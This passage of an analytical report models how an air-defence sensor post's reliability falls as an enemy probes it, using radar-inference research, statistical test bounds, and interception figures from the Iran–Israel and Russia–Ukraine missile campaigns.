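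Other quantities are slower to learn. In *Adversarial Radar Inference*, Krishnamurthy (2020) considers an enemy who watches a radar's actions to estimate the position the radar has calculated for the drone. In a simplified case where the radar's tracker and the enemy's estimator each take the other's output as input, the variance of the estimate falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of observations. Halving the variance therefore takes eight times as many observations, compared with twice as many in ordinary tracking.

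### Which assumptions would fail in the field

The evidence in these papers is theory and simulation, so their results depend on how well their assumptions describe a real encounter. Several of those assumptions would be doubtful at Tollgate.

The enemy must measure the radar's response accurately. Receivers on small drones will miss some transmissions, and the single-drone version also requires the strength of the echo at the radar, which the drone cannot measure directly. Wind also disturbs the drones' manoeuvres, so the probe that reaches the radar differs from the one the enemy intended. Krishnamurthy and colleagues have one test for noise in the response and another for noise in the probe, but report that they could not analyse the case with both, which would arise in any real flight.

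The enemy must also know the form of the radar's constraint. The size of the budget does not matter, because rescaling it leaves the test unchanged, but the enemy must know that the limit applies to price times time and how the radar calculates prices. A real scheduler might instead cap the time per object or reserve part of every second for searching. Krishnamurthy extends the theorem to more complicated limits, but the enemy must still know what they are. Other traffic can also mislead the enemy. If a friendly helicopter appears on flight 2 and makes B more important to watch, the radar's choices may seem inconsistent although its software has not changed.

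Timing could also be an obstacle. The single-drone version uses the accuracy the radar's tracker reaches after it has settled, so the drone has to keep up one pattern of movement for some time. A drone crossing the short range of a post like Tollgate may be gone before the tracker settles.

Over a long campaign, the assumption most likely to fail is that the radar's utility stays fixed. A software update, a higher alert state or an operator who marks one drone as urgent would change it. Krishnamurthy also covers utilities that change over time, but that method requires noisy measurements of how the radar's expected reward changes as it adjusts its settings, which intercepted pulses do not provide directly.

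An enemy may still be able to infer the radar's priorities when an assumption fails. If an operator overrides the software on 2 flights out of 40, the enemy can look for the largest group of flights that are consistent with each other and discard the rest. The size of this group gives the Houtman–Maks index, one of several measures Krishnamurthy describes for how close a set of data comes to passing. In the failing example above, treating the radar's budget as an eighth smaller when comparing splits would be just enough to remove the contradiction. Finding the largest consistent group becomes very hard as the data grow, but an approximate answer may be good enough for an enemy. Occasional overrides therefore protect the radar only weakly, but a lasting change of priorities makes much of the earlier data misleading.

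*Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) extends the method to a harder problem, in which a target intercepts some of the emissions from several radars working together. The method tests whether the radars coordinate, meaning that no radar could do better by its own utility without another doing worse, and then reconstructs a utility for each. In Krishnamurthy's later account, the target has to measure the total power from all the radars and a minimum for each one. The software then searches for a division of the total that would make every radar's behaviour consistent. An enemy may therefore not need to attribute every pulse to a particular radar, which is a reason not to exclude poorly attributed interceptions from the ledger automatically.

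### A radar that hides its priorities

The defender can respond by deliberately making the radar's choices slightly worse. In *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021) start from the set of utilities that fit the enemy's data. If a radar always responds optimally, its true utility tends to satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin. This puts it near the middle of the set, where an enemy who wants a single estimate would look. In the worked example, φ₁ could be anything from 1 to 5, so 3 is a natural guess. The masking method searches for the smallest changes in the radar's responses that move its true utility close to the edge of the set.

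The size of the changes needed to mask a radar's priorities depends on the utility it maximises. In simulations with 50 probes, the same degree of masking took changes about a tenth as large when the utility was a sum of squares as when it was a plain sum.

When the enemy's measurements are noisy, the radar can instead try to make the enemy's statistical test reject the radar's true utility. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Meta-Cognition*, simulated this with 20 probes and three-part responses. The enemy's test was designed to make false rejections at most 5 per cent of the time. The radar balanced its own performance against the enemy's error, and a weight set how much importance it gave to hiding.

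| Weight on hiding | Radar's loss of utility | Chance that the enemy rejects the true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.008 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 0.077 | 74% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 93% |

The losses are in units of utility, not percentages. In this set-up the best response averages about 1.2 units per probe, so a loss of 0.05 is about 4 per cent of that, and far less if it is the total for all 20 probes. The losses do not rise steadily, probably because the search for good responses is random and can settle on a mediocre one.

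The simulated enemy could hardly see what the radar was doing. Its measurement errors had a standard deviation of about 0.45, while the responses it was trying to measure averaged roughly 0.2. The exchange in the table looks very favourable to the radar, but for this reason it is weak evidence of how the radar would do against an enemy with good receivers.

*How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) further assumes that the radar knows how the enemy's measurement errors are distributed and that the enemy does not suspect deception. It also assumes that the radar receives the probes as a batch and chooses all its responses together. At Tollgate, the radar would have to respond to Monday's drone without knowing what will fly on Tuesday. The paper lists continuous interaction, and an enemy who knows about the masking, as problems for future work.

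Masking may also fail to hide the simple facts that an enemy can use most easily. A radar can make its exact utility hard to recover and still give A more time than B on nearly every flight. To conceal that preference, it would have to give B more time fairly often, which would degrade its tracking more. Quieter transmissions make the radar harder to detect but don't change its priorities.

Masking that degrades the radar's responses also lowers its reliability from the first day. If testers measure Tollgate's success rate with masking off but the post operates with it on, the figure will be too high even before the enemy has learned anything. Testers should measure the rate in the mode the radar will use in the field, and include tests in crowded skies, where a small loss of beam time is most likely to make the radar lose a track.

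## Restating a pre-contact reliability figure for later in a campaign

To restate a pre-contact reliability figure for day 60 or day 180 of a campaign, an evaluator has to combine it with the number of informative probes the enemy has made by then and with assumptions about how far the enemy can exploit a weakness. Most of the uncertainty in the restated figure comes from those assumptions.

### What a clean test leaves open

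Suppose Tollgate's designers correct the weaknesses that the 200-flight test exposed, and the new version cues the gun on all 300 flights of a fresh test with the same mix of drones. The measured success rate is 100 per cent, but a post that misses one drone in 200 would still produce a clean run 22 per cent of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). Testers therefore quote an upper bound, the highest failure rate that would give a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time. A system with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

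p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials the bound is 0.99 per cent. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses the common approximation 3/*n*, which gives 1 per cent. Testers would need about 3,000 clean flights to bring the bound down to one failure in a thousand.

An enemy that sends the same mix of drones has probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ of finding no failure in *m* probes. If the true failure rate *p* is at the upper bound, that probability is 0.05^(m/n), which falls to one half when *m*/*n* is ln 0.5 / ln 0.05, or 0.23. After 300 clean trials, the enemy could have even odds of finding a failure within about 69 probes. The ratio is the same for a test of any size, so 3,000 clean trials would raise the number only to about 690.

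This figure is cautious because it puts the failure rate at the top of the range that the test allows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should conclude from a run without failures. With trials in place of hours, their formula gives the chance of no failure in the next *m* probes as *n*/(*n* + *m*). The enemy then has a 19 per cent chance of meeting a failure within 69 probes and needs 300 for even odds. For the 200 informative probes in Tollgate's ledger, the chance of a failure is 40 per cent by this formula and 86 per cent if the failure rate is at the upper bound.

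Both calculations assume independent trials. If the testers flew ten drones on each of 30 mornings, and results from the same morning had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the 300 flights would give about as much information as 158 independent ones. The bound would rise to 1.9 per cent, and the cautious estimate of the number of probes needed for even odds would drop to 37.

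They also assume that the mix stays the same, as do most published methods. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), for example, treats each input to a classifier as a draw from a stable pattern of use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how far a clean test still holds when the pattern changes. Their case was the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, which has to respond to several classes of event. At 95 per cent confidence, their bound is

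bound = 3.0 × the largest value of (share of the class in use / clean tests on that class)

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of them on the rarest class of event. If that class grows from 0.2 to 10.2 per cent of real events, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 4 per cent. An extra 300 tests on that class would have kept the bound to 0.22 per cent.

Tollgate's clean test included 30 flights by quiet quadcopters. If the enemy raises their share from 10 to 80 per cent, the bound rises to 3.0 × 0.8/30, or 8 per cent (7.6 without the approximation). To keep it at 1 per cent, the testers would have needed 240 quiet flights. Extra flights work well for a type of drone the testers have already listed, but less well for a weakness shared by several types, such as one combination of tone and echo, because the testers don't know to count it as a class.

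### Misses the enemy can use again

A random miss, such as when a passing lorry drowns out the rotor noise, gives the enemy nothing it can reuse. If Tollgate misses one drone in 200 this way, its reliability stays at 99.5 per cent however many probes the enemy sends.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that a program that has failed on one input will always fail on that input until somebody removes the fault. A sensor, however, never receives exactly the same input twice, because wind and range vary. An enemy that repeats a successful flight will therefore sometimes fall just outside the failure region, and may get through on 60 per cent of its attempts instead of all of them.

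An enemy with a clear view can tell the two causes apart with one or two more flights. Suppose it thinks a miss is equally likely to have come from chance, in which case a repeat flight has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through, or from such a region, in which case the chance is 60 per cent. If the drone gets through again, the odds become 120 to 1 in favour of the region. If Tollgate cues on it, the probability of a region falls only from 50 to 29 per cent, so a third flight may still be worthwhile.

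The usual ranking of faults by how often they occur is also misleading when an enemy can repeat them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of use. By Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred of these faults improves reliability a tenth as much as removing one fault that appears every five years. A civilian developer therefore has good reason to leave them alone. But an enemy that finds one can trigger it on every flight, so its rarity protects the defender only until the enemy finds it.

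### The steered-attack model

A simple model needs three numbers. *R*₀ is the pre-contact reliability, *s* is the share of later attacks that the enemy steers into an exploitable failure region, and *q* is the failure rate there. The rest of the attacks keep the mix that the testers used. Reliability is then

R = (1 − s) × R₀ + s × (1 − q)

This example uses an *R*₀ of 99.5 per cent for Tollgate, halfway between the perfect test result and the 99 per cent lower bound. If the enemy steers 30 per cent of its attacks into a region where the post fails 60 per cent of the time, reliability is 0.7 × 0.995 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 81.7 per cent.

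The test could easily have missed such a region. Ray and Thakkar write a program's total failure rate as the share of inputs that fall in a troublesome region times the failure rate inside it. If all of Tollgate's failures came from one region with a failure rate of 60 per cent, that region would make up 0.5/0.6, or 0.83 per cent, of the test mix. On average, only two or three of the 300 test flights would have entered it. When the enemy raises the region's share of inputs to about 30 per cent, the overall failure rate rises from 0.5 to 18.4 per cent without any change to the software.

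The same formula gives the number of tests a suspected region needs. Thirty flights inside it without a failure would cap *q* at about 10 per cent. An enemy steering 30 per cent of its attacks there could then lower reliability only to about 96.7 per cent. Thirty more flights drawn from the general mix would probably not enter the region.

### Reliability as the probes add up

The enemy cannot steer anything until it has found the region, so *s* should grow with the number of informative probes. The simplest assumption is that the enemy stumbles on the region while sending the testers' mix, recognises it at once and from then on steers 30 per cent of its attacks into it. If a share *f* of probes meet a repeatable failure, the average value of *s* after *N* informative probes is

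s = 0.3 × [1 − (1 − f)ᴺ]

Tollgate's ledger shows about 1.1 informative probes a day, and the enemy takes 15 days to act on what it has seen. The table counts every failure as repeatable, so *f* is 0.5 per cent. The last column repeats the calculation with a failure rate of 1 per cent, the highest rate consistent with the clean test, and the enemy finds the region sooner.

| Day | Probes the enemy can act on | Chance it has found the region | Average share steered | Expected reliability | Expected reliability at the upper bound |
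|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 60 | 50 | 22% | 7% | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| 105 | 100 | 39% | 12% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| 150 | 150 | 53% | 16% | 90.1% | 85.2% |
| 180 | 183 | 60% | 18% | 88.8% | 84.1% |

The smooth decline is an average over many possible campaigns. In any single campaign, reliability stays at 99.5 per cent until the enemy finds the region, then drops to 81.7 per cent. By day 180, there is a 60 per cent chance that the enemy has found it. Commanders who plan on 88.8 per cent would then have too few reserves. If the enemy has not found the region, they would be holding back interceptors that they could use elsewhere.

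Reports should therefore separate three figures that people often merge:

- First-contact reliability applies before the enemy can act on anything it has seen. For Tollgate it is 99.5 per cent, and it lasts about 15 days.
- Campaign-average reliability determines the total number of misses. If encounters are spread evenly over the 180 days, it is 93.8 per cent, which means about 123 misses in 2,000 encounters. The first-contact figure would predict 10.
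- Late-campaign reliability determines what the post can do in the final weeks. Its expected value is 88.8 per cent, or 81.7 per cent if the enemy is known to have found the region.

If an enemy saves its largest raids for the end of a campaign, average reliability across the campaign will be closer to the late figure, so evaluators should weight each day's figure by the number of drones they expect that day.

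The table also assumes that the enemy finds the weakness by luck. Zhao distinguishes acceptance testing, which samples ordinary use to estimate how often a system fails, from debug testing, which deliberately tries hard or suspicious cases to find faults. A probing enemy is doing debug testing. If the weakness lies beyond a single threshold, a planned search may find it within a few dozen probes, and an enemy with a captured post may need only two probes to confirm it. Reliability could then fall to 81.7 per cent soon after day 15. For these enemies, evaluators should replace the chance of a lucky find with the number of probes needed for a threshold search or with a surrogate.

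### Why reliability may hold up better

The enemy may not notice a miss. If its observers misread one reaction in five, 69 probes against a post that misses one drone in 100 will produce about 14 false misses and perhaps one real one. Repeating those 15 or so probes would eliminate most of the false misses. But an input from the real region would look like a miss on only 56 per cent of repeats, so the enemy would often discard it too. Whether a drone survives is no better a guide, because most of the drones that Tollgate flags survive.

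This objection is a serious one for a post like Tollgate. An evaluator can account for it by multiplying *f* by the chance that the enemy recognises a failure when it meets one. If that chance is one in four, expected reliability on day 180 is 95.9 per cent instead of 88.8.

An enemy may also understand a weakness but lack the means to exploit it. The region might require a combination of tone and echo that no affordable drone produces, or a speed too low to carry a warhead. In that case *s* stays near zero. The same would be true of the printed patches that Zhang and colleagues tested in the desert, which stopped working once the camera was too far away.

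In their radar experiment, they trained software to find and identify vehicles in radar images, then simulated placing a foot-wide metal reflector on each vehicle. The software's score, which gives credit only when both the location and the type are right, fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect. Such reflectors are cheap, and an enemy would need to know only that the software struggles with them.

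Retraining the software on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56 per cent, which supports the strongest objection to a falling curve, that defenders learn too. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing the software update takes hours. The time needed to notice the problem varies widely because it depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide a whole scene.

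The model can include repairs. Suppose Tollgate's owners remove the weakness a fixed time after the enemy starts exploiting it, the post returns to 99.5 per cent, and the enemy finds no second weakness:

| Time until repair | Campaign-average reliability |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 97.8% |
| 90 days | 95.2% |
| No repair | 93.8% |

With a 30-day repair, expected reliability on day 180 is 98.2 per cent, higher than the 95.5 per cent the unrepaired system would have had on day 60.

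Repairs may even raise reliability above its starting value, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from the testing of a command and control system. Engineers repaired each fault as it appeared, and between the 40th and 130th failures the estimated mean time to the next one rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. That improvement of less than fourfold took an almost twelvefold increase in total running time. The enemy faces diminishing returns too. If a repair leaves only a region that causes one failure in 1,000 flights, an enemy probing at random needs about 690 probes for an even chance of finding it, compared with about 140 for the first region.

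Evaluators should not assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a system. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, after a failure and a repair, keeping the failure and the earlier successes on record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the test from zero. For Tollgate, that means keeping the lower figure until the repaired version has passed its own tests in the region where the old one failed.

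### Which inputs matter most

Once the enemy is exploiting a region, the figure that testers measure most carefully has the least effect on the restated reliability. This table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the 81.7 per cent example.

| Input | Range | Resulting reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-contact reliability, *R*₀ | 99.0% to 99.9% | 81.3% to 81.9% |
| Failure rate in the region, *q* | 30% to 90% | 90.7% to 72.7% |
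| Share of attacks steered, *s* | 10% to 60% | 93.6% to 63.8% |

To move from the bottom to the top of the first row, testers would need about 3,000 clean flights instead of 300, and the result would improve by 0.6 percentage points. They would learn far more about late-campaign reliability by using a few dozen flights to measure *q* in regions they suspect, and by asking intelligence analysts how quickly the enemy can change its drones or routes.

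The extra flights also help because a post with fewer failures gives an enemy that relies on luck less to find. If only one probe in 1,000 meets a failure, the enemy has a 17 per cent chance of finding the region by day 180, and expected reliability is 96.9 per cent. This benefit mostly disappears if the enemy plans its search or has a captured post. Like *f*, the number of informative probes and the time to repair help determine how much of the campaign the enemy spends exploiting a region.

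None of the ranges for *s* and *q* comes from a measurement, but evidence from recent wars and from red teams (groups that play the enemy in tests) can narrow them.

### Wording the statement

Zhao argues that a reliability claim should specify the version of the system, the conditions of use, the statistical confidence, the period for which it holds and the changes that require a new assessment. Zhao also keeps reliability separate from security, which covers deliberate attack and needs its own argument. The distinction is useful here because testers can measure *R*₀, whereas *s* depends on an opponent's choices. But a commander deciding how many interceptors to hold in reserve needs a number that includes both. A reliability statement can give that number and show which parts of it rest on tests.

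Some of this is already US policy. The U.S. Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger retesting after fielding, and requires a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its environment. It also requires survivability and lethality tests to include evasion and "interrogation", which it defines as querying a system to obtain information. A 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by the National Academies, calls for evaluation in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". None of these rules requires a separate reliability figure for later in a campaign.

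For Tollgate, a statement could read:

> Version 2 of the Tollgate software cued the gun on all 300 test flights: 210 by loud quadcopters, 60 by fixed-wing drones and 30 by quiet quadcopters. Its reliability is at least 99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, against that mix of drones and an enemy new to the system. If quiet quadcopters become 80 per cent of the traffic, the same test supports only 92 per cent. Without repairs, expected reliability is 92 to 96 per cent on day 60 and 84 to 89 per cent on day 180. If the enemy finds a repeatable weakness, commanders should plan for 82 per cent until a repair has passed its own tests. These later figures assume 1.1 informative probes a day and an enemy that searches by luck. They also assume, without measurements, that the enemy steers 30 per cent of attacks into the weakness and that the system fails against 60 per cent of those. This statement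 lapses if the software or threshold changes, a post goes missing, the share of any drone type doubles, or the 40 posts together miss three drones in a week.

The last trigger should seldom cause a false alarm. Together, the 40 posts meet about 78 drones a week. At 99.5 per cent reliability, they will miss three or more in less than one week in a hundred. Once the enemy directs 30 per cent of its attacks at the weakness, the posts will miss about 14 a week. The trigger works only if somebody counts the misses, and Tollgate's own records may omit them.

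## Checking the estimate against recent air-defence campaigns

The steered-attack model needs values for *s* and *q*, and recent air-defence campaigns offer only indirect evidence for them. In Iran's missile attacks on Israel in June 2025 and Russia's on Ukraine, the attacker seems to have kept firing at the same defence while more of its weapons began to get through. But those results reflect whole defences, made up of radars, launchers, crews, a limited stock of interceptors and commanders who let some missiles fall. The analysts cited here describe changes in missiles, routes and timing, and none describes an enemy probing a machine-learning classifier. NIST describes a closer case, an attack on a commercial phishing-page detector, but it was civilian.

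### Iran's missiles over Israel, June 2025

Iran launched 574 ballistic missiles at Israel between 13 and 24 June 2025. Faucon and Smith (2025) reported in *Through Trial and Error, Iran Found Gaps in Israel’s Storied Air Defenses* that 8 per cent got through in the first half of the war and 16 per cent in the second. On 22 June, 10 of 27 missiles hit. The figures came from JINSA, a research institute in Washington.

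The percentages rest on small numbers of hits. Charts in a report by JINSA's Cicurel (2025), in *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*, imply roughly these counts:

| Period | Missiles launched | Hits on populated areas | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–18 June | 441 | 35 | 7.9% |
| 19–24 June | 133 | 22 | 16.5% |
| 19–24 June, without 22 June | 106 | 12 | 11.3% |

If every missile were an independent trial, a difference as large as the one between the two halves would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. With 22 June excluded, a difference as large as the one that remains would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Most of the statistical evidence for a rising rate therefore comes from the morning of 22 June.

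The table also divides hits by launches, which doesn't measure how often the defence failed. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel 2025) cites Israeli officials as saying that 532 of the missiles threatened Israeli territory. Israel and the United States tried to intercept 322 and stopped 273, or 85 per cent. The other 49 hit populated areas, bases or infrastructure, though JINSA's own tracker counts 57 hits on populated areas alone. The missiles that nobody tried to intercept probably broke down in flight or fell in open country.

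Iran began by aiming mainly at military sites and then shifted towards cities, where Israel could let fewer missiles fall. That shift could have raised the share of missiles that hit even if the interceptors worked as well as before. Suppose the defenders engaged 189 of the first 441 missiles and all of the last 133, 322 in all, and failed to stop about 15 per cent of those they engaged in each group. About 29 missiles from the first group and 20 from the second would have hit, or 6.5 and 15 per cent of launches. Engaging all of the last 133 is an extreme assumption, because some missiles always fail on their own. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* puts that share at about 10 per cent for Iran's attack of October 2024. But even a smaller rise in the share of missiles the defenders had to engage would account for part of the increase.

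The share of threatening missiles that the defenders stopped is a better measure. Cicurel's June report gives 83 per cent for the period after Iran changed its tactics on 18 June, and 90 to 93 per cent for the whole war. According to Ynetnews' *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war*, Israel's military later lowered its overall figure to 86 per cent. If the 83 and 86 per cent figures are both right, the rate before 18 June was probably 87 or 88 per cent, so it fell by only four or five points.

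### Trial and error, or different missiles?

Some of what Iran did looks like learning from results. Cicurel reports that late in the war Iran concentrated on cities it had already hit, attacking Be'er Sheva repeatedly. It also changed which missiles it fired, when, and how many at a time.

However, Israel forced several of these changes. Its aircraft reduced Iran's launchers to about 100, from an initial total that JINSA first put at 350 and later at nearly 500. Iran's barrages shrank from about 40 missiles to a handful. The Israeli military thought this was because Iran had trouble coordinating large attacks, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025). As Iran lost launch sites in the west, it had to fire from further east, which required longer-range missiles.

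Smaller barrages are also unlikely to explain the increase in hits. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* argues that Iran's small, disorganised attacks in 2025 were easier to defend against than the roughly 200 missiles it had fired together on 1 October 2024.

Missile type is a more plausible cause. Iran used cluster munitions on 19 and 20 June. On 22 June, the day of the 10 hits, Iranian state television said that Iran had fired a Khorramshahr-4. This missile carries at least twice the payload of those Iran had used before and is probably among its most accurate. A more accurate missile aimed at a city can raise the number of hits even if the attacker has learned nothing about the defence. Both explanations would be partly true if Iran chose the missile because of earlier results, which it may have done.

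The defenders' supplies changed too. Ynetnews reports that Israel began to save its interceptors for the most threatening missiles as its stock fell. In *Burn Rate*, Cicurel (2025) identified 82 interceptors from videos by a photographer in Jordan. Iran's hit rate was one to four percentage points higher in periods when American THAAD missiles made up more than 60 per cent of the identified interceptors. Cicurel suggests that Israel may have been short of its own Arrow interceptors, or that Iran had found a weakness in THAAD and aimed at the areas it protected. Only the second explanation would be enemy learning, and videos of a few attacks cannot show which is right. Records of where each missile was heading could help, because if Iran had found a weakness, it should have sent a growing share of its missiles towards THAAD's areas after its first successes there.

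Iran's two attacks in 2024 are stronger evidence of learning, though over months instead of days. In April it mixed about 120 ballistic missiles with drones and cruise missiles, and about nine of the ballistic missiles hit. In October it fired only ballistic missiles, aimed most of them at a few targets, and 44 or 45 hit. At Nevatim airbase, the number that got through rose from 4 to 32. The Foreign Policy Research Institute attributes the increase to a deliberate change of strategy after the April failure. Iran seems to have learned how many missiles it takes to swamp a defended base. Israel had also evacuated several bases and let some missiles land there. Fetter and Wright (2025) estimate that Israel stopped 80 to 85 per cent of the missiles it engaged in April 2024, so the 85 per cent rate in June 2025 does not indicate a long-term decline.

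Jewish Insider reported that JINSA counted about 4,200 missiles and drones in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and found that defenders had intercepted 90 per cent of them. Iran had meanwhile degraded the defences by attacking radars and communication links. A later fall in the interception rate could therefore come from damaged sensors, and an evaluator would again have to separate that effect from enemy learning.

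Even if learning caused the whole increase in June 2025, we could not determine *s* or *q* from the data. The steered-attack model gives the same increase whether Iran steered 30 per cent of its missiles into a region where the defence failed 37 per cent of the time or 10 per cent into a region where it failed 94 per cent of the time.

### Ukraine's interception of Russian ballistic missiles

Russia's main ballistic missile is the ground-launched Iskander-M. Russia also uses the air-launched Kinzhal and the North Korean KN-23. Ukraine relies almost entirely on the American Patriot system to stop them.

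The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* cites the best-known figures, from the Financial Times, which show that Ukraine intercepted 37 per cent of ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6 per cent in September. *Iskander*, from the London defence institute RUSI, groups the months differently. The main series for 2026 comes from a monthly newsletter produced by the analyst Marcus Welsch with the German Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* (2026) adds a Ukrainian defence ministry figure for June 2026, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) covers the autumn.

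| Period | Share intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January–May 2025 | 16% (20 of 128) | RUSI |
| June–September 2025 | 37% (67 of 179) | RUSI |
| August 2025 | 37% | The Moscow Times |
| September 2025 | 6% | The Moscow Times |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 18% (14 of 78) | RUSI |
| October 2025 | 15% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| November 2025 | about 30% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| January 2026 | nearly 40% | Welsch |
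| February–March 2026 | about 35% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 17% | Welsch |
| May 2026 | 26% | Welsch |
| June 2026 | 40% | Euromaidan Press |
| July 2026 | 28% | Welsch |
| September–24 November 2026 | about 8% | The New Voice of Ukraine |

(RUSI rounds its figures down, to 15 per cent for early 2025 and 17 for October.)

These series do not match. RUSI's average of 37 per cent for June to September includes September, for which the Financial Times gives 6 per cent. Both can be right only if Russia fired few missiles in September or Ukraine did better than 37 per cent earlier in the summer. The sources may also count different missiles. RUSI's figures for 2025 cover Iskanders and KN-23s, while the Financial Times also discusses Kinzhals, so an evaluator should not combine them to measure a trend.

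Even within RUSI's own series, the rate more than doubled before it fell. By then, Ukrainian and American officials had already described the improvements to Russia's missiles. TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes a Ukrainian air force spokesman who mentioned decoys and mid-flight manoeuvres in May 2025, just before the best months of that year. Rates had also been low earlier, at about 16 per cent for ballistic missiles in the large attacks before April 2024, according to Carter and Kagan (2024) in *Iran’s Attempt to Hit Israel with a Russian-Style Strike Package Failed...for Now*. RUSI does see a decline since about 2024 in places where Ukraine is known to have had a Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa. Those places allow a fairer comparison than the national totals.

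### Competing explanations for the fall in 2025

A change of trajectory is the explanation that most resembles probing. Officials told the Financial Times that Russian missiles had begun to dive steeply or turn sharply near their targets. A steeper dive gives the defender less time and keeps the missile faster, and the sideways force a missile can generate grows with the square of its speed. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* suggests that Russian developers may have noticed that steeper dives got through more often and then adopted them widely. If so, Russia was choosing tactics by their results. The change needs only new mission software. RUSI considers a higher, steeper path plausible but notes that the newer Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, has hit faster targets in tests. The older PAC-2 may be easier to evade.

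Decoys are another possibility. The Iskander can release six, and RUSI thinks reports of a software upgrade are more consistent with improved decoys than with a new flight path. But it found no concrete evidence that Russia had improved them.

Russia may also have fired more often at places that no Patriot protected. RUSI counts only six Patriot batteries in Ukraine, and Missile Matters points to more attacks near the front, where Ukraine seldom places them. In *Росія отримала сигнатури Patriot* (Купновицька, 2026), the Ukrainian reserve officer Anatolii Khrapchynskyi says that Russia plans routes around the sector that a Patriot radar covers. Other experts in the same article think that the Iskander has had most of its evasive abilities from the start. An enemy that learns which sector a radar covers has learned how the defender positioned it, and could use that knowledge even if the Patriot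 stopped every missile in that sector.

Finally, Ukraine may have fired fewer interceptors at each missile. Missile Matters reports that a single PAC-3 used to succeed 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and that Ukraine once fired two or three at each target but now probably fires one. If each interceptor succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the shots are independent, at least one of two will succeed 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.35²), and at least one of three 96 per cent. Going from two interceptors to one would therefore lower the interception rate by 23 percentage points even if the enemy changed nothing. But Ukraine was already short of interceptors in August 2025, when the interception rate was high, so the shortage doesn't easily explain the sudden drop in September.

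RUSI rejects a fifth explanation, that Russia overwhelmed the defence with larger salvos. Ukraine appears to intercept a larger share of Iskanders when more of them arrive together. Welsch's figures fit this pattern. On 2 June 2026, when Russia fired 73 missiles of various types, Ukraine stopped 33 per cent of the Iskanders, compared with 26 per cent of ballistic missiles in May.

Interceptor supply fits the changes in early 2026 better than enemy learning does. Welsch links the January rise to a possible delivery of PAC-3 interceptors and the April fall to a shortage of them. An enemy's knowledge would not normally grow and shrink with the defender's deliveries.

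### Empty launchers in autumn 2026

The figures for autumn 2026 are the worst in the table and the least informative about learning. Ukraine's air force reported 26 interceptions from September to 24 November, and the research group Frontline Data Lab estimated that Russia had launched 248 ballistic and 83 hypersonic missiles. The interception rate was therefore about 8 per cent (26 of 331). *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) gives a similar rate of 7 per cent for October.

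The 8 per cent may be slightly too low, because the 26 interceptions seem to leave out Zircons, hypersonic anti-ship missiles that Russia also fires at land targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists eight Zircon interceptions, and the ministry's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists one. If the 83 hypersonic missiles include Zircons, the rate was at least 35 of 331, or 11 per cent.

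More importantly, Ukraine had very few interceptors to fire. The Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 Patriot interceptors. Its sources said that with launchers empty, nearly every ballistic missile reached its target. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month, while Frontline Data Lab's estimate comes to about 120 Russian missiles a month. If Ukraine had no reserves, the interception rate would have been only 10 per cent even if every interceptor it received had destroyed a missile.

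Nobody outside the Ukrainian and allied forces knows how many interceptors the crews fired. If they fired only the 33 or so that would have arrived over those 83 days, 26 interceptions would mean that 78 per cent of them succeeded. The national interception rate could therefore have been 8 per cent even if Russia had learned nothing new about the Patriot system.

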